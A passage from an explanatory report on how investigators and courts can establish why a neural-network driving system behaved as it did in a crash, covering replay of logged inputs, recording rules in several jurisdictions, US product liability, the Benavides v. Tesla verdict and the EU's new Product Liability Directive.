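or 89 gigabytes. An inexpensive memory chip can hold this, but sending it over a mobile connection at 10 megabits a second would take about 20 hours. The car would have to store it in a part that survives the crash. It would also have to save the smaller inputs, such as the speed readings, the route and the alignment of the cameras.

They need matching hardware, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on the order of the steps. On a machine that keeps only three digits,

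(100 + 0.4) − 100 = 0
(100 − 100) + 0.4 = 0.4

When investigators replay a crash in a data centre, the processor there may add up the same numbers in a different order from the car's chip, which can change the results slightly. These changes are usually too small to affect the driving. But if the network was close to switching between braking and driving on, they could determine whether the failure appears in the replay.

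Finally, investigators need a way to run and check these analyses. Before they try any counterfactual replay, they should check that replaying the unaltered recording produces the same commands that the car logged.

Tesla could already do much of this for its own cars, at least where it saved the video, since it reruns old failures on newer networks. Letting outsiders do it or watch is harder, because a carmaker will not want to hand over its weights, which are probably its most valuable secret. The carmaker could instead run the replay on its own machines while investigators choose the changes and check the fingerprint of the weights. The NTSB already works with the companies involved in a crash, and Tesla is a party to the Katy investigation. Investigators would still need to check that the carmaker had not selected or altered the input, which is easier if they took the recording from the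 wreck themselves.

NHTSA could probably demand a replay under its existing powers. Its July letter defines "document" broadly enough to include program libraries and the inputs and outputs of data processing. The agency would also need staff who can run a replay, or at least tell whether one was done badly.

### Recording rules in Europe and China

Rules elsewhere require more recording than the American ones, but none was written with a replay in mind.

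| Rule | Vehicles covered | What the car must record |
|---|---|---|
| US, Part 563 | Cars whose makers choose to fit a recorder | Speed, accelerator and brake for five seconds before a crash |
| EU Regulation 2019/2144, with UN Regulation 160 | All new cars since July 2024 | Speed, braking and the state of the safety systems just before, during and after a crash |
| UN Regulation 157 | Cars with Level 3 lane keeping | When the system went on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre |
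| China, GB 39732-2020 | New passenger cars since 2022 | Speed, braking and similar data around a crash |
| China, GB 44497-2024 | New types with Level 3 automation or higher, since January 2026 | The above, plus the system's operation, the surroundings and the people in the car |

The main European advance is that carmakers must fit the recorder and drivers can't switch it off. EU law also bars the recorder from storing the digits that would identify the individual car, and allows authorities to use the data only for accident research and analysis. This protects drivers' privacy, but makes the recorder less useful to a family that wants to know why a particular car stopped.

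UN Regulation 157 introduced a second kind of recorder, the data storage system for automated driving. It lists events with the time of each and, where appropriate, the reason. It has room for at least 2,500 events, or about six months of use. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version was installed at each event. These records would have immediately shown whether the system was driving when the two Teslas stopped in Florida and Arizona, and which software version was installed. But the regulation applies only to systems at Level 3 or above, so it does not cover Tesla's supervised system, even in countries that have adopted the regulation.

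China's newer standard is the most useful of these for finding the cause of a crash, because the record includes the car's surroundings, so an investigator could compare what was on the road with what the system did. It also starts at Level 3, but in September 2025 China's industry ministry published draft safety rules for driver assistance that would require recording at Level 2 as well.

None of these rules requires a carmaker to save the camera input at full rate or to keep the weights of each release. Storing the weights would cost little. At one byte per weight, a network of 10 billion weights takes up 10 gigabytes, so a hundred releases would fit on a single hard disk.

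## What courts can learn, and who must prove what

A court hearing a claim after a crash has a narrower task than an investigator. It has to decide whether the carmaker owes somebody money, which it can sometimes do without finding out why the network drove as it did. It can also order the carmaker to give evidence to the people suing it, who otherwise see little of what the carmaker tells regulators.

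In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. A claimant generally has to prove that the product had a defect, that the claimant suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. The claimant must show that each of these is more likely than not. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

### Ways to prove a defect

Suppose a lorry hits the car after the unneeded stop, and an injured passenger sues the carmaker. The passenger's lawyers could try to prove a defect in several ways.

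| Argument | What the claimant must show | For the unneeded stop |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | This car differs from the maker's intended design | Its weights differ from those of the official release |
| Risk and utility | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and the car was not reasonably safe without it | Another network, sensor or safeguard would have prevented the stop |
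| Consumer expectations | The car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect | People don't expect a car to stop on an empty motorway |
| Failure to warn | The warnings were inadequate, and this contributed to the harm | The maker did not tell drivers about such stops |
| Inference from a malfunction | Such events normally result from a defect, and other causes don't fully explain this one | The logs rule out the driver and a broken part |

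A manufacturing defect is unlikely, because every car with the same release has the same weights. The passenger could argue that no engineer intended the network to brake for shadows. But a court would need a specification to compare the network with the intended design, and the developer never wrote one for this behaviour.

The risk-utility test is the hardest to apply to a network. With the ten-line planner, an expert could propose a higher confidence threshold, but a network has no line of code that sets one. The expert could replay the scene through a newer version of the network and show that it drives on, but the carmaker could reply that the newer version fails in other scenes. To answer that, the expert would need test results that only the carmaker has.

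Legal rules also make it harder for claimants to prove a design defect. Florida courts judge a design by the technical knowledge that existed when the manufacturer made the product, and it is unclear which date applies to a car whose software changes every few weeks. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars claimants from using a later improvement to prove a defect, although they may use it to show that a precaution was feasible if the manufacturer disputes that. Claimants will often find it easier to propose an alternative outside the network, such as stricter monitoring of the driver or a limit on where the system works.

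Under the consumer-expectation test, the claimant has to show that the car was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or foreseeable use. Florida does not require proof of an alternative design, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) confirms. The test is fairly easy to meet when a car stops on an empty motorway, but harder where people have no clear expectations, for example about how a supervised system should handle a deep puddle.

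William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman have proposed comparing the software with a careful human driver. A jury could watch video of the crash and decide whether such a driver would have braked. The comparison suits driverless cars best, because in a supervised car a human shares the driving. It would settle who pays for one crash, but a network that fails it could still be safer than human drivers overall.

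Many states also let a jury infer a defect from the event itself, but a claimant who relies on this without an expert takes a large risk. Insurance Journal (2026) reports on a New York case in which a Tesla driver alleged that a touchscreen made them lose control. Judge Nelson Román ruled for Tesla because the driver had offered no expert testimony, which the court held is required for defect claims about complex vehicle software.

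The passenger must also prove causation. In Florida the defect must have been a substantial factor in the injury, but it need not be the only or main cause. The carmaker would surely point out that the lorry driver had 12 seconds to notice a stationary car. That might reduce the carmaker's share of the damages without defeating the claim.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami returned the first American verdict holding Tesla liable for a death involving Autopilot. The car was a 2019 Model S with an older Autopilot, not an end-to-end driving network, so the verdict is not evidence of how such networks drive. It does show that a court can hold a manufacturer liable even when experts cannot fully explain the system.

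According to the court's order, George McGee was driving on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, on 25 April 2019. Autopilot limited the speed to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

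Tesla did not dispute that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but had not sounded a warning or used its emergency brakes. One of the claimants' experts could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself. The claimants' lawyers called the relationship between the two systems "opaque".

Judge Beth Bloom still let the jury hear the design claim, because the alleged defects did not depend on the answer. The claimants' experts objected that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, monitored drivers too weakly, and did not make the car warn or brake for obstacles it had detected. Tesla replied that it had never designed the system to brake in such a situation, but Bloom answered that this was what the experts considered defective.

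The logs were especially useful as evidence about driver monitoring. In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, but McGee usually regained access within a few minutes by parking briefly and setting off again. An expert argued that a week-long lockout would probably have prevented the crash, and Bloom noted that Tesla had since introduced one. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defence law firm WSHB, the manufacturing defect claim failed because the car had not departed from its intended design.

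### The missing crash data

The claimants nearly went to trial without their best evidence. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers right after the crash, then marked its own copy for deletion. Two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. For years Tesla told the claimants it did not have the snapshot.

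In 2024 the claimants got the computers back from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer, but an outside specialist in Tesla's hardware objected that it might start updating itself and destroy evidence. The specialist worked from a copy of the computer's memory instead, and within minutes found the deleted data and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot. An Autopilot engineer testified that somebody at Tesla had probably deleted the server copy too, but Tesla later told the court that it had had the data all along. Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay the cost of recovering it.

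The specialist made an annotated video from the data. It shows the car detecting a vehicle at about 170 feet (52 metres) and a pedestrian at 116 feet. At 62 mph, the car would have covered 52 metres in 1.9 seconds. Braking at 8 m/s² from that speed takes 48 metres, so immediate emergency braking could barely have prevented the collision. A warning at that moment would hardly have helped a driver who needed 1.5 seconds to react, so a useful warning would have had to come earlier, for example when the car detected the stop sign.

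Both sides claimed the video helped them. Tesla's lawyer told the jury it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react, while the claimants' lawyer emphasised that the car had detected the danger and given no warning. The video showed what the software had detected and where it planned to drive, but not why it didn't brake.

### The verdict and the appeal

The jury found Tesla 33% to blame. Tesla has to pay $243 million, about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The claimants were bystanders, and Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that in most states a driver who sued Tesla would have received nothing under the same division of blame. The families of the two drivers killed in stationary Teslas in Florida and Arizona could therefore face a much harder case if a jury put most of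 the blame on the drivers.

Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that the evidence about the missing data had prejudiced the jury. Judge Bloom rejected the motion, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

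Business groups set out the industry's objections to the verdict in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that consumers did not expect the missing features, and that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering a safety technology that one driver misused. They expect such verdicts to discourage carmakers from adding new safety features.

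On the first point, the claimants reply that other carmakers already restricted similar systems to suitable roads, and that the NTSB had recommended this in 2017. On consumer expectations, McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and the court weighed Tesla's own marketing when considering whether the danger was obvious. The warning about innovation is harder to judge because nobody can observe the features that carmakers decide not to build.

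The brief's objection to automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane applies directly to the unneeded stop. It argues that the feature would have made the car brake more often for phantom threats, and that the car behind might then hit it. This is a reasonable objection to that feature, but not to restricting which roads the system can be used on or to monitoring drivers. Liability could also distort a network's training. If juries often punish carmakers for failing to brake but rarely for braking needlessly, developers have a reason to accept more unneeded stops.

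The punitive damages are more vulnerable on appeal than the finding of liability. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that they have no legal basis when the jury mainly blamed the driver. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That cut would reduce them to roughly $130 million.

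### Suits over end-to-end versions

Tesla began giving customers version 12 of FSD, its first end-to-end version, in early 2024. No published order appears to have required Tesla to disclose the weights or training data of that version or any later one.

In the closest case, over the crash in Katy, Texas, the victim's family sued Tesla and the driver within a week, alleging that the driver assistance was defectively designed (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). A car using FSD in June 2026 was very probably running an end-to-end version, but the published findings do not give the version number. Because the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, the family may have a stronger case against the car's response to the pedal than against the network's decisions.

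Other cases have settled before a court could rule. In June 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a pedestrian's death in Arizona involving FSD (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). That crash happened in 2023, before customers had version 12. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported another settlement in September. A settlement compensates a family sooner but usually leaves the evidence private. The Benavides claimants said they turned down a confidential offer because they wanted the public to know what had happened.

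### What claimants could ask for

In federal court, each side can demand material that is relevant and proportionate to the case, and can ask to inspect or test data the other side holds. Trade secrets are not automatically exempt, but the judge can issue a protective order that lets only lawyers and approved experts see the material, often on an offline computer in a secure room.

The right to test a network matters more than the right to read its weights, because an expert would learn almost nothing from a printout of 10 billion weights but a great deal from a counterfactual replay. The carmaker could run that replay on its own machine.

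A court would probably reject a demand for all the training data as disproportionate, given the size of Tesla's fleet. A claimant could instead ask for clips of bridges in low sun, engineers' reports of false braking, and tests comparing software releases. These would also help show what the carmaker knew, which matters for claims about warnings and punitive damages.

Claimants should act quickly, because cars overwrite their logs and software. A company must preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it doesn't take reasonable steps to do so and electronic data are permanently lost, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets the judge repair the harm to the other side. But the judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the data before telling jurors to assume that the data were unfavourable to the company. That intent is hard to prove, as the Benavides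 claimants found.

### Experts and evidence made by machines

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods reliably. Judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs and whether the field accepts it.

Counterfactual replay should do well on these questions, because the other side's expert can repeat it with the same weights and recording. Maps of influential pixels and explanations the network generates are easier to challenge, because they may not reflect what actually caused the network's output.

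A weak explanation could still reach a jury. Bloom emphasised that Rule 702 requires reliability, not certainty. She admitted one expert's opinion on lockouts although it drew partly on informal conversations with Tesla owners, but excluded the same expert's opinions on driver training and unfinished "beta" software because the expert had not explained how either led to the crash.

Bloom's ruling on Tesla's crash tests is also relevant to simulation. Tesla's expert had tested three other makes of car to show that none would have avoided the collision. Bloom excluded the daylight tests, in which the cars approached the back of another car at 25 mph, because they differed too much from the crash. She allowed the night tests, in which they approached the side of a car at about 60 mph. A replay of the original recording should meet this standard more easily than video from a learned simulator,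 which the other side could challenge frame by frame.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine output offered without an expert witness, except output from simple scientific instruments. A document in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Committee Agenda Book* (2025) suggests that judges applying the rule might ask whether the training data were representative, whether opponents had enough access to the program, and whether anyone had validated the program in similar circumstances.

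The committee decided in May 2026 not to advance proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, and any version is at least three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee scheduled a conference with technical experts for 15 October. The Justice Department considers the rule unnecessary because Rule 702 already covers machine-generated evidence, according to Williams's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026). A witness statement in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) adds that parties are unlikely to offer complex machine output without an expert anyway.

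In a crash case, what a party must show depends largely on what it uses the network's output to prove. If the network listed a lorry under the bridge, a claimant could use the list to show that the software reported one, even if the report was false. A carmaker using the same list to prove that a lorry was there would have to show that the detector was reliable. If either side used the list to prove why the car braked, that side would also need evidence that the list had influenced the braking.

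### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 will soon make such claims easier. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant still has to prove defect, damage and a causal link, but a court must presume some of these in certain situations.

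| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The carmaker fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect |
| The claimant shows that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | A defect |
| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The car was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link |
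| Proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The duty to disclose begins once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. For the unneeded stop, a recording of the empty road and a log showing no pedal input should be enough. The court could then order the carmaker to produce further logs, test results and reports of similar stops. If the carmaker refused, the court would presume a defect. A collision from behind is a typical result of stopping in a live lane, so the court would probably also accept that the defect caused the crash.

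The carmaker could dispute that the stop was an "obvious malfunction", since nothing had broken. The claimant could then rely on technical complexity. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example and states that claimants need not explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult.

How much this presumption helps claimants depends on how national courts interpret "likely". If it means a probability above 50%, the presumption would add little under the American standard of proof, because a claimant who could show that would already have won. It could make a large difference in Germany, where a judge normally has to be fully convinced of a fact.

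Manufacturers have reason to worry about trade secrets and about claimants who sue mainly to search their files. Under the directive, disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must be able to protect confidential information. Manufacturers can also rebut every presumption. A carmaker that had kept the weights and the camera input could replay the stop and show, for example, that the network had reacted to a real object. This would be much harder without them, so the directive gives carmakers a good reason to save both.

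It is less clear whether a claimant could demand a replay. The duty covers evidence that the carmaker already has, and the preamble extends this to documents it can create by compiling or sorting existing material. A replay arguably goes further, because it requires a new run of the network.

A carmaker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence looks weak for the unneeded stop, because a test with low sun under a bridge could have revealed the defect. The relevant period also includes any time the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which can last as long as the manufacturer supplies updates.

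The directive also divides blame differently from Florida law. In Benavides, Tesla owes only its 33% share of the compensation, whereas under the directive a third party's part in causing the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The manufacturer can try to recover some of the money from the third party. If the injured person was partly at fault, as an inattentive driver might be, the court can reduce the compensation or refuse it.

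Cars already on the road stay under the previous directive, from 1985, which has no comparable disclosure duty or presumptions. Most of the Teslas that drove the 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands are therefore outside the new rules, at least in the form in which they were sold. Since software now counts as a product, a claimant could argue that a network installed by an update after 9 December is a new product even if the car is older, and the courts will have to decide whether it is.
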